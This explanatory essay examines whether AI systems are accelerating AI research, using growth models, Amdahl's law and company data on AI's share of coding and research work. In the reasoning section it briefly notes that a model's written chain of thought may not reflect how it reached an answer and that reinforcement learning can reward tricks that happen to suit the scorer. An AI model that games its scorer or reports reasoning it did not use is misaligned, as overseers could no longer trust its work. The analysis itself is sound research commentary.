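# Is AI already accelerating its own development, and can genuine reasoning be told from pattern reproduction?

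## What do self-improvement and reasoning mean here, and how are they connected?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building their successors. In its full form, the loop needs no human work. The idea was speculative for decades, but by 2026 the leading AI companies had made it a stated aim and reported that their existing models did much of the work of building the next ones. People disagree about whether this help speeds up AI progress and whether any speedup compounds. They also disagree about whether the models reason at all or only reproduce patterns from their training data. The two disputes are connected in AI research because a system that recombines known methods and one that finds new methods can perform similarly on a test yet sustain progress for very different lengths of time.

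### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its core is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the process of setting the weights.

The work starts when a researcher thinks that a change to the network's design, training data or training procedure will make the result better or cheaper. Someone codes the change and tries it on a small model, since a full-size run costs too much to repeat for every idea. The computing power ("compute") used in these trials is called experiment compute. Ideas that succeed on the small model go into the large training run. There, the network predicts each fragment of a huge body of text, code and other data from what came before, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

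Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored better. The scorer may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run software tests on code. Models trained this way often write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. Training compute is the computation a developer uses to train the model itself, as opposed to trying out ideas.

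Then the developer evaluates the model, largely with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, gives the model a real codebase and bug report, and the model has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how the company uses its Claude models in its research, AI models' scores on SWE-bench rose from low single digits to near perfect in two years.

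In practice these stages overlap and repeat. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, therefore sorts the labour by kind: deciding what to work on, designing, building code and datasets, running the training and evaluations, analysing the results, and communicating them. It lists over sixty tasks, each with a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

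AI can enter at all of these points, but it does best on tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. At each release, Anthropic gives its new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company warns that the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and does not carry over to real training runs. AI also helps fix problems that interrupt training. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, work that Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days. In evaluation, models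 already judge other models' output. A large training run is harder to shorten because the chips still have to do the arithmetic, and the companies say that people still set the priorities.

Researchers use compute multipliers to measure progress that does not come from more chips. A compute multiplier is the factor by which a better algorithm or training method reduces the computation needed for a given capability. If a new design matches the old model's performance with half the operations, its multiplier is 2. Effective compute is training compute times the accumulated multipliers, so a run of 10²⁶ operations with a total multiplier of 4 equals a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations at the old efficiency. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the gain from human-led research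 at roughly fourfold a year within a single company. If that company also tripled its training compute each year, its effective compute would grow twelvefold a year. AI systems that found such improvements faster would raise effective compute without more chips, and this is the main route people have in mind when they talk of AI improving itself.

### Four claims under one name

Leading companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Some count any AI contribution to improving a model, while others count only a fully autonomous process, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report. That range covers at least four different claims, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

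The weakest claim about self-improvement is that AI helps with AI research, and hardly anyone denies it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Uplift measures this help as the factor by which AI tools multiply what a person or team gets done in a given time.

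A stronger claim is that AI speeds up progress overall, which requires a comparison with how fast the whole enterprise would have moved without AI. A large speed-up in one activity can produce a much smaller one overall. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 80 of them coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The project now takes 28 hours, so it is only about 3.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain. This is Amdahl's law, and Anthropic ran into it when Claude began writing much more code and human review became the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a similar reservation about its own figures. Its researchers each ran more experiments as they took up coding agents, but the company's available compute also grew considerably, so the increase cannot all be attributed to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration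 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the question from outside the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found most informative.

Compounding means that each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. A company that cuts the time between model generations from twelve months to six, and stays there, has doubled its pace without compounding. If each generation instead took three-quarters as long as the one before, the intervals would run 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, and their sum would stay below 48 months however many generations followed. No real process could continue this way indefinitely, but the arithmetic explains why compounding alarms people in a way that a doubled pace does not.

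People often use the word more loosely. Anthropic writes that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never acquires good research judgement. Its reason is that each engineer now steers far more work than before. That supports a speed-up but leaves open whether the next one will come any sooner. Similarly, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told the AP that the process gets faster as AI does more of it, because AI works much more quickly than people. This is true, but that kind of gain stops when there are no human steps left to replace.

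The final claim is that the loop runs without people. Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet". *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements on the Epoch AI scale, Claude led 26% of the research and development work and was fully autonomous in none of it. Autonomy and compounding can each occur without the other. Progress would compound with people still in the loop if each model raised their productivity by enough, while a fully autonomous loop would not compound if every generation had to wait equally long for chips.

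### From Good's machine to a company target

The British mathematician Irving John Good described machine self-improvement in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, leaving human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

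The last step of Good's argument is the doubtful one. Even if a machine can design a better machine, the argument doesn't establish how much better the new one will be or how long it will take to build. Suppose the first successor improves on its parent by one unit and every later one by half as much as the one before. The machines will keep improving forever, but their total gain will never exceed two units. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore treats the matter as a question about growth rates, specifically how much a system gains when it reinvests its cognitive work in improving itself. Good also starts from a machine that already surpasses people at everything, including design, whereas the claims of 2026 start from systems that do some parts of research very well and need people for others.

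OpenAI set itself the goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and says that, by its own measurements, it has done so. It defines the intern as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced person several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI wants people to supervise that system too, so the loop would still include humans, and the company says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Elon Musk sounded less hesitant in March, when ABC News quoted him as saying that humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in the development of Grok, the models made by his company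 xAI.

These companies sell the models whose abilities they describe, which is a reason to treat their accounts with some caution. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account.

### Reasoning and pattern reproduction

Irving John Good thought that machines were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation, but that people had the advantage in imagination (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Much of the current debate about reasoning is over whether this is still true.

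In a textbook exercise, one pipe fills a tank in 3 hours and another fills it in 6, and the student has to find how long they take together. In an hour they fill 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 of the tank, so the answer is 2 hours. If this exercise and its solution appeared many times in a model's training data, the model can reproduce both the answer and the working from memory. But a model that has only stored that solution can't work out how long two clerks take to sort a sack of mail together if one would take 4 hours alone and the other 12. To solve the new problem, a model has to add 1/4 and 1/12, which shows that the clerks sort 1/3 of the sack in an hour and finish in 3 hours.

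Some cases fall between recall and reasoning. A model might have learned to multiply the two times and divide by their sum. This formula gives 2 for the pipes and 3 for the clerks, so the model passes the altered version without anything we would call understanding. Detecting this requires changing the problem's logic as well. If the second pipe drains the tank while the first fills it, the tank gains 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6 of its volume an hour and takes 6 hours to fill, but the formula still gives 2. Success on the mail problem therefore rules out plain recall of the tank solution but little else, and researchers disagree about how much a problem must change before solving it counts as "reasoning".

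Pattern reproduction, in this dispute, means answering by recalling or lightly adapting material from training. Ordinary benchmark scores are poor at detecting it because of contamination, which occurs when test questions, answers or close variants appear in the training data. If the tank exercise has leaked, a model that remembers the answer scores as well as one that calculates it. The perturbation test addresses this by altering a familiar problem while keeping its logic, as the mail version does. Reading the chain of thought is not enough, since a model can recall the working along with the answer, and the text it writes may not match the way it reached the answer. Knowing that a model has had reinforcement learning doesn't settle much either, because that training strengthens whatever earned the score, which may be a general method or a trick that happens to suit the training problems.

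### How the reasoning dispute bears on self-improvement

If the sceptics are right that models only recombine known methods, AI systems doing AI research might run out of useful combinations. Anthropic allows for something like this. It says more data and compute may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the network design that all current frontier models use. Thickstun thinks past attempts to have models improve other models brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Aguirre thinks the companies are now much closer to such leaps.

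However, a model that only recombines existing ideas could, by working nonstop, speed research up a great deal before it ran out of combinations. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, as Anthropic points out, and most of the progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Hyperdimensional illustrates this with invented numbers for a company with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of whom look for efficiency gains within the current approach while 200 look for new approaches. The company then gives the 800 a large number of automated assistants. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times the researchers would turn Amodei's fourfold yearly gain into a fortyfold one. The essay calls this unlikely because the human researchers may already have been finding most of the gains that were practical to use. It also considers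 a doubling to eightfold, a rise of a fifth to 4.8-fold, and a worst case in which the company finds the same gains as before, only sooner. None of these outcomes requires a model to have an original idea. The outcome depends mostly on how many ordinary gains remain to be found, which tests of reasoning can't measure.

Even if the models do reason, that does not guarantee acceleration. A company with a thousand promising ideas and enough experiment compute to test fifty of them gains little from one more idea. Good reasoning would still help, because a better judge of ideas would pick a better fifty and might see without a test that some must fail. But many effects show up only in large models, and finding those requires a large run. OpenAI expects that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Anthropic expects that if AI development became fully automatic, its pace would depend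 on the supply of compute and on how quickly the systems found ways to use it more efficiently.

So settling one dispute would not settle the other. Evidence that AI has sped up research over a year or two is compatible with the models either reasoning or reproducing patterns. The difference matters most for how long the gains would last, and even there it is not sharp. The Transformer is the standard example of a real invention in the field, but its designers kept attention, a mechanism that earlier translation systems already used, and removed the recurrent network around it. Given enough attempts, a system that only recombined known methods might have found the same design by removing parts and testing the result.

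## When would AI's help with AI research compound?

Better AI can do more research, but each improvement researchers find leaves fewer to find, and the remaining ones are usually harder. AI's help compounds only if the extra research more than makes up for the extra difficulty. Most attempts to work out when that happens adapt the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of how research effort turns into technology. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives the AI version in steps. A slightly fuller version, with experiment compute as a separate input, is enough to state most of the disagreement.

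### The growth model

Let S be software quality, which is another name for the accumulated compute multiplier. Its growth rate, g, is the proportional increase in S per year:

g = d × L^(aλ) × C^((1−a)λ) × S^(−β)

- L is research labour and C is experiment compute.
- a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour relative to compute. At a = 1 only labour matters.
- λ (lambda) is the returns to research effort. If λ = 1, doubling both labour and compute doubles the growth rate. Below 1 it does less, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work.
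- β (beta) is how fast ideas get harder to find. With labour and compute unchanged, each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β), which is 0.62 when β = 0.7.
- d is a constant for everything else that makes research more or less productive.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI did all of it, doubling the software's efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L would grow in proportion to S. This assumes that software which takes less compute to train also takes less to run. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis of image recognition in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

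If L is proportional to S and C is fixed, g is proportional to S^(aλ−β). The growth rate rises as software improves only if aλ is greater than β. If the two are equal, software improves at a steady exponential rate. If aλ is smaller, software still improves, but its growth rate falls.

If λ = 1, β = 0.7 and a = 1, the exponent is 0.3 and each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by about 1.23. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes just under five and the one after that about four. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 28 months. If a = 0.5 instead, the exponent is −0.2 and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by about 0.87. The first three doublings then take 6, 6.9 and 7.9 months, and ten take about ten years. AI does all the research labour in both cases, so full automation is not enough for compounding.

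The constant d does not appear in the condition, so a one-off rise in every researcher's output would speed up progress without making it compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. A company's number can be above 1 before anyone notices a speed-up. In the example with a = 1, growth is only 23% faster by the end of the first doubling, which would be hard to see in noisy data.

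Taken literally, that example also implies infinite progress after 32 months, which nobody expects. In the model, the next doubling after the tenth takes about three weeks, whereas training a new generation of AI can take months. Forethought's paper shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time each round of the loop takes shrinks towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without such a date. Eth and Davidson also count training time as an obstacle, though they think more efficient algorithms could keep shortening training runs.

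### Amdahl's law

AI does part of the research and people do the rest, so the part people do limits the overall speed-up, as Amdahl's law describes. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Even if AI did 80% of the work instantly, research would be only 1/0.2 = 5 times faster. Since writing code is only part of research, the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer that Anthropic reports could accompany a much smaller rise in the pace of research.

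Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup rises quickly as the human share of the work shrinks, from tenfold at 90% automation to twentyfold at 95%. Eth and Davidson also get a factor of 20, reasoning that if AI takes over 95% of the tasks, all the researchers move to the remaining 5%, which then get twenty times as much human effort as before. The law thus limits the speedup from a given degree of automation, but it doesn't rule out compounding if automation keeps increasing.

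*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI progress as raising both the share of research tasks that AI can do ("capability") and the amount of work a unit of compute yields on those tasks ("efficiency"). In this model, growth keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law), and if only capability improves, a fixed supply of AI labour has to spread over more and more tasks.

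Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly the human share of research work shrinks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes in half of its attempts. From these horizons and the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. This assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI, but deciding which experiment to run could be quick for a person and still hard for AI.

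### Replacing one input with another

Amdahl's law assumes that doing more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. Economists describe less rigid cases with production functions, which give the output for any combination of inputs. The growth model above uses the Cobb–Douglas function, in which research effort is L^a × C^(1−a), where L is labour and C is compute. With a = 0.5, a thousand times the labour and the same compute produce about 32 times the effort. Each extra unit of labour adds less than the one before, but enough labour can raise research effort to any level, even if compute stays fixed.

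Constant-elasticity functions, of which Cobb–Douglas is a special case, make the ease of replacement adjustable:

effort = (a × L^ρ + (1−a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, the company uses σ% more compute per worker. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth in each case, again with AI doing the labour and compute fixed. The table gives their conditions in the symbols used here, and the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour when a = 0.5.

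| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Condition for compounding |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times | λ > β |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 32 times | aλ > β |
| 0.5 | 2 times | β < 0 |
| 0 | no gain | β < 0 |

If σ is below 1, the shortage of compute caps research effort. Compounding then requires a negative β, meaning ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed team of people could set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible. So a small difference in σ, from slightly above 1 to slightly below, completely changes the long-run outcome, though it would make little difference to a company's research in any one year.

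### Estimates of the returns

Nobody can measure λ and β separately with much confidence, but their ratio, r = λ/β, is easier to measure. r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. If compute is no constraint, AI's help compounds when r is above 1. The worked example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.7, has an r of 1.43.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in 1.5 months, and the pace keeps rising. Research gets harder in both cases. The threshold is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

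For real software, Eth and Davidson draw mainly on Epoch AI's estimates of r. The median for computer vision is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson also allow for improvements that these figures miss, such as better fine-tuning and entirely new capabilities. They think each of two such allowances might double r, and their best guess is about 1 to 4. These allowances rest largely on judgement, and without them the evidence closest to modern AI includes values above and below 1.

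Tadepalli gets a lower r, 1.07, by dividing the recent growth rate of efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by that of research staff at leading companies (about 2.4-fold). Both of Tadepalli's conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs across their published ranges. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out experiment compute. The least certain input is the pace of efficiency gains, with published estimates ranging from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Knowing it would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

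Ho and Whitfill, in an essay for Epoch AI, argue that such data can't settle the question. They estimate r for language models by counting published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Their central value is 1.89, according to Tadepalli's comparison of the literature. But the count misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models borrowed from computer vision. When they use staff and computing power at OpenAI instead, their inputs imply an r of about 0.96, but that measure ignores academic research. Their output data are also limited, since they have only an average rate of software progress and must assume that it was constant.

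They also doubt that the model applies here. Jones designed it for economies whose inputs grow by a few per cent a year, but it is now being used to describe research labour growing by orders of magnitude. With infinitely many excellent researchers, it predicts infinite progress in five minutes, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. It also treats more copies of the same AI as equivalent to a smarter one, but infinite copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably achieve little. This last problem could bias the estimates in either direction, because smarter researchers may be worth far more than the model assumes, or intelligence may be much harder to raise than efficiency.

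These are good reasons to distrust the exact values of r, but they don't make a value below 1 more likely than one above it.

### Would compute hold research back?

Even a high r wouldn't be enough if AI researchers spent most of their time waiting for chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024, using 27 company-years of data. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, that suggests compute and researchers can substitute for each other. On this basis, they estimated σ at 2.58, well within the range where a shortage of compute would not stop an explosion.

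But frontier models were also growing, so an experiment large enough to be informative in 2016 might be far too small in 2024. Whitfill and Wu's alternative model therefore counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run a company could afford. With this model, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier-size experiments.

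Neither number deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments in their data constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, because it falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated another way, just inside the range where compute becomes a ceiling.

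The underlying disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. This works if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but not if they have to test ideas near the frontier, because better algorithms also improve the frontier model. A company whose chips could run three full-size experiments before the improvement can still run only three afterwards.

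Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers, or check how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They concede that the largest such test would need enough compute for a frontier training run, so few organisations could carry it out.

Cobb–Douglas is a middle position, in which the result depends on a, the weight given to labour. An efficient company divides its spending between labour and compute according to how much each contributes, so researchers estimate a from spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7, labour's share of American research and development spending. Ho and Whitfill use AI companies instead, where they think about two-thirds of research spending goes to compute, which makes a about one third. In the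 example with λ = 1 and β = 0.7, a weight of 0.7 is exactly at the threshold, while a weight of one third multiplies the growth rate by 0.78 at each doubling. The lower weight also cuts Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. The figure from AI companies seems the better guide, since research in general needs far less computing than AI research does.

The analysis so far holds compute fixed to isolate the effect of software, but it is not a forecast. Suppose instead that a = 0.5 and experiment compute grows at a steady rate. With a fixed human workforce, software growth settles at about 0.7 times the growth rate of compute. If AI does the labour on a fixed set of chips, software growth settles at 2.5 times the growth rate of compute, so research ends up three and a half times as fast without compounding.

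Compounding could also come from chips, since AI might design better ones or help factories make more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives odds of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements, and loops that involve factories would also be slower than the software loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect software with research in other sectors and with the money that economic growth makes available. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if task automation advances fast enough, which is much the same condition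 as in Tadepalli's model.

### Exhausting the easy improvements

The growth model treats β as constant, and the estimates of β come mostly from periods when people did the research. If AI does the research, ideas may get harder to find much more abruptly. AI does best where results are quick and cheap to check, so it could use up most of the improvements of that kind and then stall at those that need slow or expensive tests, such as new network designs.

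Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", and give two reasons why a spurt would end. First, some improvements have a low ceiling. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can be made at most twice as fast. Second, as AI reduces some parts of the cost, the part it can't improve comes to dominate. Suppose training costs 100 units, 50 of which AI knows how to reduce. Halving those 50 three times brings the total to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25. The gains shrink from 1.33-fold to 1.2-fold to 1.11-fold, and the total can never fall below 50. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the cost of training instead of the researchers' time.

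Tadepalli describes a related model, by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which research is like picking apples and AI can reach only up to a certain height. A taller picker makes rapid progress at first, then runs out of apples it can reach. On this view, measuring an AI system just after its release, on problems that only people have worked on, would overstate its long-run contribution.

The argument is a strong reason not to extrapolate from a run of quick optimisations, but a less convincing reason to think that acceleration must end. The efficiency gained in one spurt helps to train the next model, which may find improvements the last one could not, and a new idea from a human researcher can open up more small improvements for AI to make. If new models arrive before the old ones run out of improvements to find, the spurts could merge into steady growth. Whether AI's help is compounding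 then depends on how much of each model's added ability came from AI's own improvements, and how much from more chips and human ideas that would have arrived anyway.

### The strength of the loop now

Cunningham and colleagues also make a rough estimate for AI as it is, with people still doing much of the work. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that merges many benchmark scores, and multiply three quantities:

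- The return to research is about 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, which means that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- The response of research effort to capability is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the index.

Acceleration sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1, so one more point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which makes the product about 0.6. On these numbers, AI is speeding up research without compounding, although they think the gain per point has been rising.

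The link from capability to research productivity is the one they know least about. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% figure comes from people's own reports of their productivity, and faster engineering need not mean equally faster research, so the true figure may be lower. But the threshold is uncertain too. One estimate they cite puts the improvement in software efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, that would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would already be enough.

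## How much of the work inside AI companies do AI systems now do?

Whether AI's help is close to compounding depends on how much more research people get done as the models improve. Most of the public evidence on this comes from the AI companies, which count the code their models write, log what their agents do and ask staff how much faster they work. Estimating the pace of progress from these records of research activity requires extra assumptions, and the estimate changes a good deal depending on which are used.

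### Code and running time

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines of code added to Anthropic's shared codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic thinks 80% is an underestimate, because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes files that other software generated. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that figure also counts scripts and experimental code.

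Claude's share of the lines can overstate its share of the work, because an engineer may spend an hour working out what a change should do and another hour checking it, and every line still counts as Claude's. Output per engineer is better evidence, since it would hardly have grown if Claude saved people little time. It was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 was about eight times its 2024 level. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores quality.

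Anthropic estimates the quality of Claude's coding by having a Claude model judge whether each session did what the user wanted without corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The judge may miss the same mistakes as the model it is judging, and engineers may give Claude different tasks as the models improve. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agrees.

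Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to it, so the gain was the value of the fixes rather than four years of saved labour.

OpenAI found that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour in its research organisation in mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. Running time is an even looser measure of output than lines of code, because an agent that spends all night on a bad approach adds as much to the total as one that spends it fixing a serious bug.

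OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part. Researchers had also begun to ask each other for less help. They posted fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, and attendance fell at the office hours where teams helped researchers troubleshoot experiments, which one team stopped holding. This evidence is modest but harder to inflate than a count of code, because researchers would presumably have kept asking colleagues if the agents had not solved their problems.

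People still guide much of the work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That fits Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development work and did none of it fully autonomously.

### Choosing what to try next

When someone else sets the goal, Claude can already outdo skilled people, as it did in Anthropic's code-optimisation test. Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can decide what to try. The company found 129 moments when researchers took a detour during sessions with Claude in early 2026, while working on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It showed Claude models only the work before each detour and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.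 Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better in hindsight. Opus 4.5's score of 51% therefore does not mean it chooses as well as the researchers do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten had room for improvement, a model that did better on 64% of those and 20% of the rest would have the better idea about 24% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either score because the models faced the same moments, but it amounts to only about 17 of the 129.

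In its most ambitious example, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a whole research project on an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, which made the task much better specified than most research. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

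### From lines of code to research output

In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to work out how much more research an eightfold rise in code represents. Kwa used a Cobb–Douglas production function, this time with code and all other work as the two inputs:

research output = code^b × (other work)^(1−b)

If code output rises by a factor M and other work stays the same, research output rises by M^b, where b is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. Kwa used M = 8 and b = 0.5, roughly the median value people gave when asked what was reasonable, and got 8^0.5, or about 2.8. On this estimate, coding agents help as much as making every researcher 2.8 times as fast at everything.

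The uplift depends heavily on b. It is 2 if coding was a third of the job and 4 if it was two-thirds. It depends much less on how easily code can replace other work. Kwa repeated the calculation with different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution, keeping b at one half and assuming that researchers always divide their time to produce the most research.

| σ | Speed-up in coding, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
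|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster spend less of their time coding. Producing eight times the code then requires a very large speed-up per hour of coding, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects on the estimated uplift almost cancel, but only because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), where small changes in σ don't affect it. If code output had risen thirtyfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of about 3.5 at σ = 0.5 and 8.5 at σ = 2.

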